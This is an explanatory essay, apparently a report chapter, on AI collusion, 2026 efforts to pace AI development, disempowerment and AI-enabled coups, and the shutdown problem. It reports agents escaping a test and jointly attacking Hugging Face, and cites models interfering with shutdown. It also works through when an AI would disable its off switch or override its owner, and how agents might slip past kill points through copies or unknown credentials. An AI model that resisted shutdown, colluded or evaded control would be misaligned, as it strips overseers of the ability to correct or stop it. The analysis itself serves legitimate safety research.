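Gans then assumes that an AI can improve only by switching on other AIs with narrower goals, and that gaining power requires an AI that specialises in it. To gain power, the paperclip AI would therefore have to create a power-seeking AI that was stronger than itself and had a different goal. That AI would take the paperclip AI's resources and use them to gain more power, so nobody would make any paperclips. The paperclip AI foresees this and never switches it on, because it would have the same problem controlling that AI as people have controlling AI. It would still create AIs for research, since on Gans's assumptions they could not seize anything, and it would get its materials through trade.

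One objection is that the parent could give its offspring the goal of collecting resources and handing them over. Gans answers that the offspring could never be quite sure it had finished. Because switching itself off would be irreversible, it would keep running and gathering power in case its parent needed more. He admits that the argument fails if an AI can improve itself directly and still keep its original goal, and he leaves open whether it can.

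That possibility seems quite likely for software. An AI might run a copy of itself on more computers, or make small changes and check each one before going further. Gans's proof also assumes that a power-seeking offspring is certain to betray its parent. Suppose the parent expects to make 100 paperclips without help, 10,000 with a loyal offspring and none with a disloyal one. It should take the risk if the chance of loyalty is above 1%. If it expects people to shut it down tomorrow, it has even less to lose. The argument applies best to an AI that is confident of a decent future and is no better than people at controlling its successors.

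### What competition needs

Competition needs several independent systems of comparable strength. If five shops set prices with the same model, their customers may face only one pricing policy. It is unclear how much variety among the agents helps. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* cites work by Keppo and colleagues that found less collusion when the agents differed, but Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues found that pairs of different models colluded about as much as pairs of the same model.

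The systems also have to refrain from colluding, and they could collude over more than price. Brin would reward AIs for reporting each other, but they could agree to stay silent and share the gains, much as sellers share a market. Hundreds of OpenAI's agents cooperated in an attack on the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, so agents can coordinate on something far more harmful than the price of water. A human regulator that paid for reports would have to offer the AIs more than they gained by staying silent, and would need some way to check the reports.

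Finally, competition disciplines a supplier only if customers notice the harm and bear it themselves. Volkswagen's customers did neither, and they liked the cars' fuel economy. A customer who wants help with a cyberattack will leave a supplier that refuses for one that agrees, so competition rewards the more dangerous system. Even a customer who is harmed can punish the supplier only by buying elsewhere next time. That may be enough when a vending machine overcharges for water, because its sales are frequent, but it doesn't help when the first mistake is irreversible.

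## Political coalitions and the 2026 attempts to slow AI development

People can act together against others, as sellers do when they agree on a price, or to protect themselves. Legislators, judges, officials and voters, for example, may together stop a president who tries to stay in office illegally, even if none of them could do so alone. In 2026, AI companies, their employees and two governments all tried to build protective agreements on AI development.

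### How weak parties restrain a strong one

Suppose one actor holds 40 units of power and six others hold 10 each. The strong actor can defeat any three of the others, but a coalition of all six has 60 units. If members leave, whether the coalition stays ahead depends on where they go. The table gives the coalition's strength first, then the strong actor's.

| Members who leave | They join the strong actor | They stay neutral |
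|---|---|---|
| **None** | 60, 40 | 60, 40 |
| **One** | 50, 50 | 50, 40 |
| **Two** | 40, 60 | 40, 40 |
| **Three** | 30, 70 | 30, 40 |

If one of the six members changes sides, the two sides are equal, and if a second joins it, the strong actor has the majority. The strong actor can therefore offer two members a share of what it takes from the other four, instead of fighting all six.

Members also have to expect each other to act. Suppose a member gains 5 by joining a coalition that wins, loses 20 by joining one that fails, and gets nothing by staying neutral. It should join only if the chance of winning is above 80%. The coalition needs five of the six potential members to outweigh the strong actor, so this member needs at least four of the other five to join. If each of them is 90% likely to join, independently of the rest, the chance of getting four or more is about 92%, and joining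 is worthwhile. If each is 80% likely, the chance is only about 74%, and the member stays out. The others reason the same way, so a small loss of confidence can prevent a coalition that all six want to succeed.

Confidence that others will cooperate is not enough if a member can still do better by cheating. Suppose six AI developers each get a payoff of 6 if they all slow down, but one that secretly continues at full speed gets 8. Trusting the others makes cheating safer, so the developers need a penalty to deter it. The�probability of being caught times the penalty must exceed the gain from cheating (p × S > g). The gain here is 2, so with a penalty of 3, the probability of being caught must be more than two-thirds.

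People who want to slow AI disagree, in effect, about whether developers would keep an agreement to slow down if they trusted each other to keep it. If so, public promises and inspections might be enough, but developers who would cheat anyway need an enforcer.

### The employees' letter

On 28 July 2026, days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken out of a test, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It launched with 1,134 signatures from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. By mid-September it had 1,293, and Perez lists Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Shane Legg of Google DeepMind among the signers.

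The employees' open letter had support from management. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger thezvi noted with approval that both OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed the letter by the next day.

The signers wanted the American government to support an international effort to develop the technical and legal tools for pacing automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the research that produces their successors. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) describes these as tools for slowing development if that ever became necessary. The signers did not ask anyone to slow down yet, and they acknowledged that no company was in a position to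 do so alone. Anthropic weakened its own pledge to pause in February for the same reason.

The letter was not binding, and no company changed its plans because of it. It did give developers better information about each other. Before July, an executive at one company could only guess whether senior people at its rivals would support a slowdown, and afterwards he could see which of them had signed. In the example of the six members, this kind of information raises an estimate from 80% to 90%. But people give up very little by signing a letter that asks somebody else to act, so the letter was weak evidence of what any company would give up.

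### Amodei's essay and the replies

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) went further, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve their models more slowly. He wrote that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build the next generation. He was also alarmed by the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents could take over much of the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

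Under Amodei's proposal, companies would continue training models but take enough time to make each one safe, and outsiders would confirm that they had. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense when campaigners proposed one in 2023, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. Current models misbehave in ways that researchers can learn from, so he believes an extra year or two of study could greatly reduce the risk.

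Amodei's plan begins with embedded evaluators. Each company would give a team from an outside organisation the kind of access its own employees have, so that the team could check whether the company kept its safety commitments and examine how it trained its models. Banks already have resident supervisors who work in this way. Anthropic committed to this step unilaterally. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify it.

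The evaluators would raise p, the chance that someone notices a company breaking its word. They would not supply the penalty, S, because they can report a violation but cannot fine anyone. A company that was neither expelled nor fined would lose only some reputation, and Volkswagen's customers showed that such a loss can matter little.

A shared speed limit also raises a problem under competition law, because rivals that agree to hold back their products look much like a cartel, whatever their motive. Amodei accepted that some forms of coordination would need government support and asked for waivers from antitrust law, according to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*. Altman promised to match the commitment on evaluators and said that OpenAI did not need an exemption or a new law to begin. The two positions are compatible because companies can admit evaluators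 individually, while a shared speed limit requires an agreement between them.

Other chief executives were friendly but vague. Elon Musk of xAI wrote "Dario is right." Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the essay the right path forward and promoted his own plan for an industry standards body. Microsoft's Satya Nadella supported independent auditors but wanted control to rest with a wider group than a handful of companies. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither Altman nor Musk had endorsed the whole plan.

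Musk later added that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding them would not address much of the danger that Amodei described. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, so keeping the models from customers would not have prevented the attack.

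The investor David Sacks made the simplest objection. He wrote that if these companies did not want to build superintelligence, they could agree not to build it, and that demanding their preferred regulations first would look like blackmail. This argument is persuasive if the developers only lack confidence in each other, but it fails if each would cheat on the agreement. It also leaves out the legal risk of making one.

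Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, called the plan "a cartel by any other name". Clément Delangue of Hugging Face said that a few companies could not solve AI safety behind closed doors, though he also asked to join Anthropic's evaluator programme. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that commercial pressure makes AI more dangerous, but objected to letting the industry police itself. He noted that Anthropic was ahead in the race and preparing to sell shares to the public.

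An agreement can survive its members' selfish motives, since coalitions last longer when their members benefit from them. Motives matter less than who bears the burden. Embedded evaluators inconvenience the leading companies that admit them. An expensive licence could be a minor expense for those companies but put a start-up out of business, which would protect the leaders without slowing them much. Gomez's complaint is therefore much stronger against a speed limit that the leaders write for themselves than against the evaluators.

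### The White House accord

On 29 September President Trump announced the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". The heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it, as did OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Jeff Bezos of Amazon and Nadella attended the meeting with Trump but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. Nadella had backed independent auditors about two weeks earlier.

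Under the one-page accord, each company is to monitor its models for dangerous abilities and keep them from breaking into other computers. An internal team checks whether this monitoring works, and then an outside auditor does the same. An independent board committee receives both sets of findings and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

No court can enforce the accord, though Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that it names no common auditor or single testing method. A company could therefore choose a lenient auditor and a test its models were sure to pass.

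The accord also left out the main point of Amodei's essay, a limit on the pace of development, and promised inspections instead. This promise still had some value because it brought in Meta and Nvidia. Nvidia's chief executive at the time, Jensen Huang, had dismissed AI companies' safety concerns as marketing earlier that month.

On 3 December, the companies and the government agreed on dates for carrying out the accord, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies were to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December. Minimum internal standards were due by 31 January 2027, and the companies would "aim" to hold the board committee's first meeting by then.

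The earliest danger Amodei described, six months after his essay, would arrive in mid-March 2027. On the agreed timetable, the standards would be about six weeks old by then, so auditors would have had little time to find out whether they worked. By comparison, when the same government used export controls in June to force Anthropic to withdraw a newly released model, it took three days.

### The United States and China

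American companies have little reason to accept limits on the speed of AI development if they expect Chinese companies to ignore them. In September, Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping agreed to open a channel for discussing AI safety (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). The White House said a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

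Neither the American nor the Chinese government wanted to slow down. Trump rejected Amodei's proposal with the words "whoever wins AI wins", and the Chinese newspaper Global Times called Amodei's essay an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve an American monopoly. Alberto quotes both responses in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Xi has promoted open-source AI as a way for poorer countries to avoid depending on others. That would make a pacing agreement harder to enforce, because nobody can recall an open-weight model once it is released.

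The dialogue had modest aims. Before the two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, the American Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the dialogue should prevent misunderstandings, share ways of testing advanced models, keep human judgement in control and let each country warn the other of serious incidents. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reported these aims and his warning against illusions about the two countries' differences.

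Bessent said after the meeting that the presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision made with AI. He told CNBC that neither country should launch a major military operation without a human taking part, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). China's state news agency gave a more general account, in which Xi told Trump that they should work together to keep AI under human control. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes both versions. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) also reports an agreement on "minimum guardrails" but does not explain what they are.

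Bessent mentioned no way of checking that either army complied. Checking would be difficult, because a missile looks the same whether a person or a program chose its target, and a government could remove the person with a software update. The promise may still be useful. Both presidents fear an accidental war, so neither gains much by breaking the promise in peacetime. The temptation to break it would be greater in a war, when an army that waits for human approval may lose to one that does not.

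On the day of the meeting, Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders, "We oppose any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI" (The Daily Jagran, *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'*, 2026). SI is his administration's term for AI. He also said the technology had some bad elements and needed careful management.

Three days earlier his Commerce Department had tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres. These rules were binding and were meant to slow a rival. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* lists chips among the large disputes the leaders left unsettled. Control over chips could one day provide the penalty that an international agreement lacks, because a government that broke the agreement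 could lose its chip supply. As long as the United States uses that control to stay ahead, China has good reason to distrust any agreement that depends on it.

None of the agreements reached between July and early December limited how fast anyone could develop AI. The most concrete results were that two companies promised to admit evaluators and six promised to hire auditors. All the agreements applied to developers and governments. If a developer lost control of its system, its auditor and board committee could only tell the developer that this had happened.

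### Would an AI's allies fear being next?

A powerful AI system can make offers to members of a coalition against it. The strong actor in the example needs only two allies, which might be other AI systems, a government losing a war, or a company close to bankruptcy. Hanson gives a reason to expect these potential allies to refuse.

In his Quillette essay, he notes that any group with a temporary majority of force could seize everyone else's property. For example, working adults could kill all the retired people and take their savings. He argues that they hold back partly because they fear being robbed next, and that even very powerful organisations therefore seek broad support and some assurance of peace afterwards.

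By this argument, two of the six members should reject the strong actor's bribe, because once it has absorbed the other four, it will hold 80 units against the two members' 20 and will no longer need them.

The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo offered what amounts to a counterexample in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020). Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, far too few to defeat the Aztec empire. He won two years later because tens of thousands of local people fought beside him, above all soldiers from Tlaxcala, a state the Aztecs had been attacking for decades. In Peru, Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca ruler in 1532 with 168 men, just after a civil war, and then recruited peoples who resented Inca rule.

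The same arithmetic shows how a weak newcomer can win. Suppose the Aztecs had 40 units, six neighbouring peoples had 10 each and the Spaniards had only 5. With four of the neighbours as allies, the Spaniards would lead a force of 45 against 40. All six neighbours together had 60 and could have removed the Aztecs without the Spaniards, but they did not trust each other enough. The Spaniards supplied a leader, some better weapons and an occasion to act.

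Tlaxcala's choice was reasonable at the time. The Aztecs were a familiar danger, while nobody in Mexico had seen what Europeans did after a conquest. The Spanish crown later rewarded Tlaxcala with privileges, including relief from some taxes, but the Tlaxcalans still came under colonial rule. Fear of being next restrains people only if they recognise the threat and face no more urgent one.

The usual objection to this comparison is that smallpox killed a large part of the Aztec capital's population before the final siege, and an AI might have no such advantage. Kokotajlo's third case is a partial answer, because Afonso de Albuquerque seized ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal with a small fleet, in places where people already had the diseases Europeans carried. A better objection is that all three men are famous because they succeeded. About 300 Spaniards marched into Florida with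 Pánfilo de Narváez in 1528, and four survived. The cases show that a small force can take over by recruiting allies, but not how often it would.

They also show that a recruiter looks for people with a grievance, as Cortés did. Hanson wants to avoid giving AI systems one. He warns that enslaving AIs that can resent it may provoke a revolt, and argues that leaving them free would cost little. AIs are easy to copy, so he expects their numbers to grow until their wages barely cover the cost of running them, which would make an AI worth little to its owner. Leaving AIs free might keep some of them out of a revolt, but it would not address the grievances of people, who could also be useful allies.

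### When rulers no longer need people

A coalition whose members become weaker loses even if they stay loyal. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue that people influence governments and companies partly by voting and shopping, and partly because those institutions cannot function without them. A government needs workers to tax, officials to carry out its orders and soldiers to fight. It therefore has reason to keep people educated, healthy and reasonably content, even when nobody forces it to.

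AI could remove that reason even if no AI system revolts or intends that result. Companies replace workers with AI because it is cheaper, and governments replace officials with it because it is faster. Taxes increasingly come from firms that employ almost nobody. Those firms can spend their profits on lobbying to change the law and on persuasive media to change what voters want. Each time people lose influence, the next loss becomes harder to resist.

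Suppose that six groups of citizens have 10 units of power each because the state needs their work, taxes and military service, and that the government has 40. If automation reduces each group to 6, the six together have 36 and can no longer restrain the government, even if no group defects. The coalition loses its majority once each group has lost a third of its power, which could happen long before machines do every job.

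The employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" are an early case. They are influential because their companies would struggle without them, and a threat to resign together would worry their chief executives. But their letter was about the automation of AI research, which is their own work, and their threat to resign becomes less effective as AI systems do more of that work.

Hanson's example of retired people does not seem to answer this argument. They keep their pensions and savings despite doing little paid work and no fighting, but they also vote, have working children and belong to a group that most workers expect to join. Of these advantages, humans in a world run by AI systems would have only the vote, and that would depend on whoever counted and enforced it.

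Hanson accepts that a sudden change could ruin people who own nothing except their ability to work. He suggests that they buy insurance that pays out if robots take most jobs, backed by a worldwide portfolio of assets such as computer hardware, energy and land. This would replace wages with income from property, but courts would have to keep enforcing the insurance policies of people who were no longer useful. He is less troubled than Kulveit and colleagues by the prospect of humans no longer running civilisation, provided that AIs earn their positions under the same rules as everyone else. This disagreement is partly about values, which evidence cannot settle.

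Another reply is that people could ask trustworthy AI systems for help, and these could warn voters that they were losing influence and help them organise. Kulveit answered such objections in *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches* (2025). He complained that people who think about the economy assume the state will protect everyone, while people who think about the state assume that voters or culture will keep it honest, so each group leaves the problem to another part of society. He also thought that leaving it to future AIs was too convenient. His complaint is fair, but the reply has some force, because workers in earlier centuries had no adviser who understood the whole economy and worked for them.

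Oil states provide some evidence for the argument, since governments that live on oil revenue rather than taxes often give their citizens little say. Norway, however, has enormous oil revenue and remains a democracy. *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), an essay by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine on the same danger, points out that Norway had strong democratic institutions before it found oil. If that is the explanation, people would need to secure their rights while governments still depend on them. But Norway's government still needs Norwegians as officials, police and soldiers, so its example does not show what would happen if a government did not need its people at all.

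*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes a faster version. Someone who seizes power illegally normally needs many people to obey, and any of them may refuse. In August 1991, hardliners in Moscow tried to overthrow the Soviet government, but elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament and the coup collapsed within days. A leader with AI soldiers and AI officials might not need anyone's agreement.

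Davidson and colleagues describe several ways this could happen. A head of state might openly replace officials with AI systems that obey only him. Someone at a developer might secretly train a model to serve one person, and the model could stay loyal to that person after the army or the government adopted it. Or a few people might keep the most capable systems for themselves and use that advantage to plan a coup. Davidson and colleagues recommend rules against helping with a coup, audits for hidden loyalties, and wide access to powerful systems, so that a plotter would face opponents with similar tools.

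Hanson usually answers that rivals would have similar tools anyway, so the disagreement is mainly about what happens without intervention. A developer that keeps its best model private for a few months could upset this balance. Musk's suggestion to continue research but withhold the results from the public carries that risk.

The 2026 agreements do little to address this danger. An outside auditor might search for secret loyalties, but the White House accord doesn't require that search. Bessent reported a promise to involve a human in major military decisions, but this would not stop a coup, because a general who personally ordered ten thousand drones to surround a parliament would satisfy it. The protection in 1991 came from many people who could each refuse.

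AI soldiers could be trained to refuse unlawful orders too, and this may be the most direct substitute for troops with a conscience. But a machine would then have the final judgement on whether a command is legitimate, and that might one day include a command to switch itself off.

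## The off-switch game and whether a system would let itself be shut down

An AI soldier that judged which orders were lawful might refuse an order to switch itself off. Any capable system with a goal has a simpler reason to refuse, which is that it can't achieve the goal once it is off. The computer scientist Stuart Russell summed this up as "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". This reason is harmless in a system that cannot affect the switch. *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) gives the example of MuZero, a game-playing program that almost certainly does not know that people can turn it off and has no way to stop them. The reason becomes dangerous when a system can disable the switch, talk its operator out of using it or copy itself to another computer.

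### A game with an off switch

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyzes when a machine would choose to keep its off switch working. The machine's goal is to satisfy a particular person's preferences, but it is uncertain what they are. For example, an assistant might find a cheap, non-refundable flight. The value of the booking to its owner, U, is +10 if she wants the flight and −20 if she does not. The assistant thinks there is a 90% chance that she wants it.

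The assistant has three choices. It can book the flight without asking, which stands for disabling the switch. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can propose the booking and wait for her to allow it or switch the assistant off.

| | She wants the flight (90%) | She does not (10%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Book without asking** | +10 | −20 | 7 |
| **Switch itself off** | 0 | 0 | 0 |
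| **Wait for a faultless owner** | +10 | 0 | 9 |

A faultless owner allows the booking when U is positive and stops it when U is negative. Waiting therefore yields the larger of U and 0, whatever U turns out to be, and its average cannot be lower than that of either alternative:

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

Here E means the average according to the assistant's beliefs. Waiting is worth 2 more than booking because the owner prevents a 10% chance of losing 20. The assistant keeps its off switch, without any fear of punishment, because it learns something useful from her decision.

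An assistant that was certain of U would gain nothing by waiting. If it knew that she wanted the flight, booking and waiting would both be worth 10, and any chance that she would press the switch by mistake would make booking better.

### When people make mistakes

Suppose the owner makes the wrong decision with probability e. She then allows a good booking with probability 1 − e and a bad one with probability e, so waiting is worth

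0.9 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.1 × 20 × e = 9 − 11e

Booking without asking is still worth 7, so the assistant does better by ignoring her once e exceeds 2/11, or about 18%. If she decided by tossing a coin, waiting would be worth only 3.5.

Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, allow the two kinds of mistake to have different probabilities. In this example, an owner who never allows a bad booking but refuses more than 22% of good ones gives the assistant a reason to bypass her. An owner who approves everything gives it no such reason, because waiting for her is worth 7, the same as booking, but she also provides no protection against bad bookings. A system can therefore look perfectly obedient because its owner never tells it to stop.

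The system also tolerates fewer mistakes from its owner as it becomes more confident. If the assistant were 99% sure that its owner wanted the flight, it would do better to ignore her if she erred more than about 2% of the time. At 99.9%, the limit would be about 0.2%. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that ignoring people is sometimes right, and say it would be irresponsible for a driverless car to let a toddler travelling alone switch it off. But a system far more capable than people might refuse to let any adult switch it off for the same reason.

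This would be harmless if the system's confidence were justified. Suppose it is 99% sure but right only half the time, and the owner errs 5% of the time. It books without asking and loses 5 on average, whereas waiting would have gained 4.25. Designers could deliberately make the system less confident, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that too much doubt makes a system less useful, especially when it has many actions to choose from. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) concludes that people who reason imperfectly can expect a robot to keep its off switch only if the robot is uncertain about what they want, so developers should avoid models that leave this uncertainty out.

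### When people know less than the system

Even a faultless person may lack information that the system has. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) describes an assistant that helps a user delete files. Only the user knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the assistant knows which version its code suits. The four combinations are equally likely, and the table gives the value of running the code in each.

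| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| **Version 1.0** | +3 | −5 |
| **Version 2.0** | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits for permission to run code, the user should refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, which is worth 1 on average. The average rises to 1.75 if the assistant runs old code without asking and waits only when the code is new. Old code never does much damage, and the user can now infer that any code the assistant asks about is new. Sharing all their information would raise the value to 2, but a person may be unable to absorb everything a powerful AI system knows.

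Garber and colleagues also prove that a system that knows everything the person knows can do as well as possible without ever waiting for the person's decision. Giving the person more information can even make the system wait less often.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out another limit of their game, which is that the assistant can learn what the person wants only from her decision. An assistant that could also find out by reading her emails might disable the switch, read them and then decide for itself. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, adds that an AI agent might not value learning, or might doubt that it would learn people's actual preferences.

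In all these versions of the game, the system aims for what the person wants. A misaligned assistant might value the booking at 10 whether or not she wanted the flight. Booking without asking would then be worth 10 to it, and waiting for a faultless owner would be worth only 9, because she would refuse one time in ten. The off-switch game is therefore a good argument for building systems that are unsure what people want, but it gives little reason to expect that a system that already has the wrong goal would let itself be shut down.

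### What Thornley proved

The philosopher Thornley considers agents with almost any goal. Thornley defines the shutdown problem as designing an agent that shuts down when somebody presses a button, does not try to prevent or cause that, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Three theorems show how hard it is to meet all these conditions at once.

The first concerns an agent that can leave the button alone, try to stop people pressing it or try to get it pressed. If the agent prefers what happens when it stays on, it will try to stop them, and if it prefers what happens when it is off, it will try to get the button pressed. Suppose staying on is worth 100 to the agent and being off is worth 20. The chance of shutdown is 50% if the agent leaves the button alone and 10% if it tries to stop people pressing it. The expected value is then 60 for leaving the button alone and 92 for trying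 to stop them, so the agent tries to stop them.

Thornley assumes that the agent thinks at least one step ahead, has consistent preferences and favours a better chance of an outcome it prefers. He also assumes that the agent cares only about results, so it would avoid tampering with the button only if tampering led to a worse result.

The second theorem makes it unlikely that a useful agent could avoid this result by having no preference about the button. Thornley imagines an agent that discovers facts and can find from 0 to 5 in either a short life or a long one. Between lives of the same length, it prefers the one with more facts. There are 36 ways to pair a short life with a long one, and the agent can be indifferent about at most six of them. For example, if it is indifferent between a short life with three facts and a long one with two, it must prefer a short life with four facts to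 the same long one. It therefore has a preference in at least 30 pairs, and often a reason to tamper with the button.

The third theorem covers agents that must give something up to tamper with their own shutdown. Suppose an agent would rather discover 101 facts tomorrow than 50 today, and will be shut down tomorrow unless it spends today preventing it. The agent will give up today's 50 facts to prevent the shutdown. More patient agents will give up more, and Thornley argues that agents need patience to be useful.

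Developers could try to train an agent to dislike tampering with its shutdown button. They might reward it for leaving the button within reach, but it could still mislead the operator, make a decoy button or get another agent to block the real one. Training against each trick might teach the agent to avoid only those tricks. Its dislike of tampering might also be too weak to stop it when tampering would bring an unusually large reward. Developers cannot yet reliably measure how broadly the dislike applies or how strong it is.

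Thornley's preferred line of research drops the assumption that an agent can rank every pair of outcomes. Somebody choosing between two careers may prefer neither, and may still prefer neither when one employer offers an extra £100 a year. Someone who was indifferent between them would take the extra £100. An agent that lacked a preference between short and long lives in this way could still prefer more facts to fewer when comparing lives of the same length, but it would have no reason to give anything up for a longer life.

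### Learning from interruptions

An agent that learns by trial and reward may come to avoid shutdown without understanding it. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and if it rains while the robot is outside, a person shuts it down and brings it in, so it earns nothing. Outdoor work therefore earns 0.5 on average, so the robot learns to stay inside. If it could disable the shutdown button, it might learn to do that instead.

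Orseau and Armstrong propose making an interruption a temporary change in the robot's own behaviour, so that the robot does not learn to treat it as part of the job. They call a learning method safely interruptible if it still learns what would earn the most reward if nobody interrupted it again. Q-learning, which Calvano's pricing programs use, has this property under certain conditions. It judges an action by the best step that could follow, even if an interruption forces a different one. Sarsa, a related method, judges an action by the step that actually follows, so interruptions distort what it learns, but a simple modification fixes this.

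The robot also has to keep exploring, so it cannot obey every interruption early in training. Under one schedule in the proof, it could obey up to 90% of the time after 100 visits to a situation and 99% after 10,000. Orseau and Armstrong also assume that the robot can get from any situation to any other, which rules out irreversible accidents. Their result is more reassuring about a robot that learns from many small interruptions than about a powerful AI system, which might do permanent harm the first time it ignores one.

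### Do these results support fears of catastrophe?

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), the philosopher David Thorstad accepts that agents may sometimes resist shutdown. But he argues that the usual arguments do not establish, without further assumptions, that agents would resist when continuing to run would cause human extinction or something comparable. An agent may have several goals, including respect for people, and a catastrophe would set back many of them.

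Thorstad's main objection to Thornley's first theorem is that it describes an agent that nobody has yet asked to stop. He gives the example of his dog, which would rather eat something disgusting it finds on a walk but drops it when told to. A request can also change what an agent believes. In the example where staying on is worth 100 and being off is worth 20, suppose an urgent warning convinces the agent that staying on carries a 10% risk of a disaster worth −1,000. Staying on is now worth 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 1,000 = −10, which is less than 20, so the agent prefers to be off. An agent that cares about people's wishes may also dislike ignoring a request, even if it would have tampered with the button before being asked.

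This reasoning depends on the agent believing the warning and caring about the disaster. Neth's doubts apply to the first condition, and a misaligned system may not meet the second. Thorstad replies that an agent that does not always do what people want is still very different from one that would ignore an emphatic warning of catastrophe, just as his dog sometimes disobeys him but will not eat him.

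Thorstad also criticises a result by the researchers Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar. They assume that a trained agent is equally likely to have learned any goal that fits its training, no matter how differently those goals would make it behave in new situations. Because many of these goals favour staying on, they conclude that the agent will probably avoid shutdown. Thorstad answers that models do apply what they have learned to new cases. For example, a model that has learned not to steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one. This is a strong objection to treating all the goals as equally likely, but it is less reassuring about a situation that training could not imitate, such as a real chance to escape human control.

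Some models have interfered with shutdown in tests, but Thorstad's review leaves it uncertain whether they would do so if their instructions were clear and continuing would cause serious harm.

Thorstad also argues that the proposed solutions can make an agent perform worse. Thornley, Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained simple agents to have no preference between short and long lives, and these agents choose between them at random. Suppose a short life offers one coin and a long life offers 100. An agent that chooses each half the time collects 50.5 coins on average, while an ordinary agent would always choose the long life and collect 100. Thorstad points out that this loss has no upper limit, since the long life could offer any number of coins. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge the problem. A developer might reasonably accept the loss in a system that could do irreversible harm, but competition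 would push the developer towards the ordinary agent.

Thorstad shows that the theorems do not prove that a catastrophe is likely. But anyone who relies on a powerful AI system to stop when asked also has to assume something about its goals, and nobody can yet check that assumption with much confidence. A switch that works without the system's cooperation avoids this problem, provided it can shut down every copy of the system.

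### What a switch can reach

In a 1951 radio talk quoted by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, Alan Turing suggested that people might keep machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments". For a modern AI agent, the power supply is only one of several points where people can intervene, and different people control each one.

| Where | Who can act | What stops | What may continue |
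|---|---|---|---|
| **The developer's service** | The developer | Every agent that gets its answers from that service, or only those on chosen accounts | Agents using another company's model, and copies of the model elsewhere |
| **The agent's credentials** | The operator, or the bank, shop or website that issued them | Actions that need those passwords or keys | Actions through other accounts, and orders already placed |
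| **A cloud provider's machines** | The company renting out the computers | Whatever runs on the machines it turns off | Copies at other providers or on private computers |
| **The chips** | Whoever has them in their building | All computing on those chips, including unrelated work | Copies on other chips |

The developer's service is usually the most convenient place to halt an agent, because most of the best models run only on computers that their developer controls or rents. The agent's program may run on a customer's laptop, but if the developer refuses its requests, the program has no model to choose its next step. The agent would have to break into the developer's systems to get around this, but its operator can connect the same program to another company's model, as the operator of the agent MJ Rathbun did.

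Revoking credentials is more precise. A bank can cancel an agent's access to one account while the agent keeps answering its owner's emails. Revocation works best if the operator gave the agent its own passwords and kept a list of them. If the agent shares its owner's password, revoking it locks out the owner too. An agent that has created new accounts may also hold passwords nobody else knows about.

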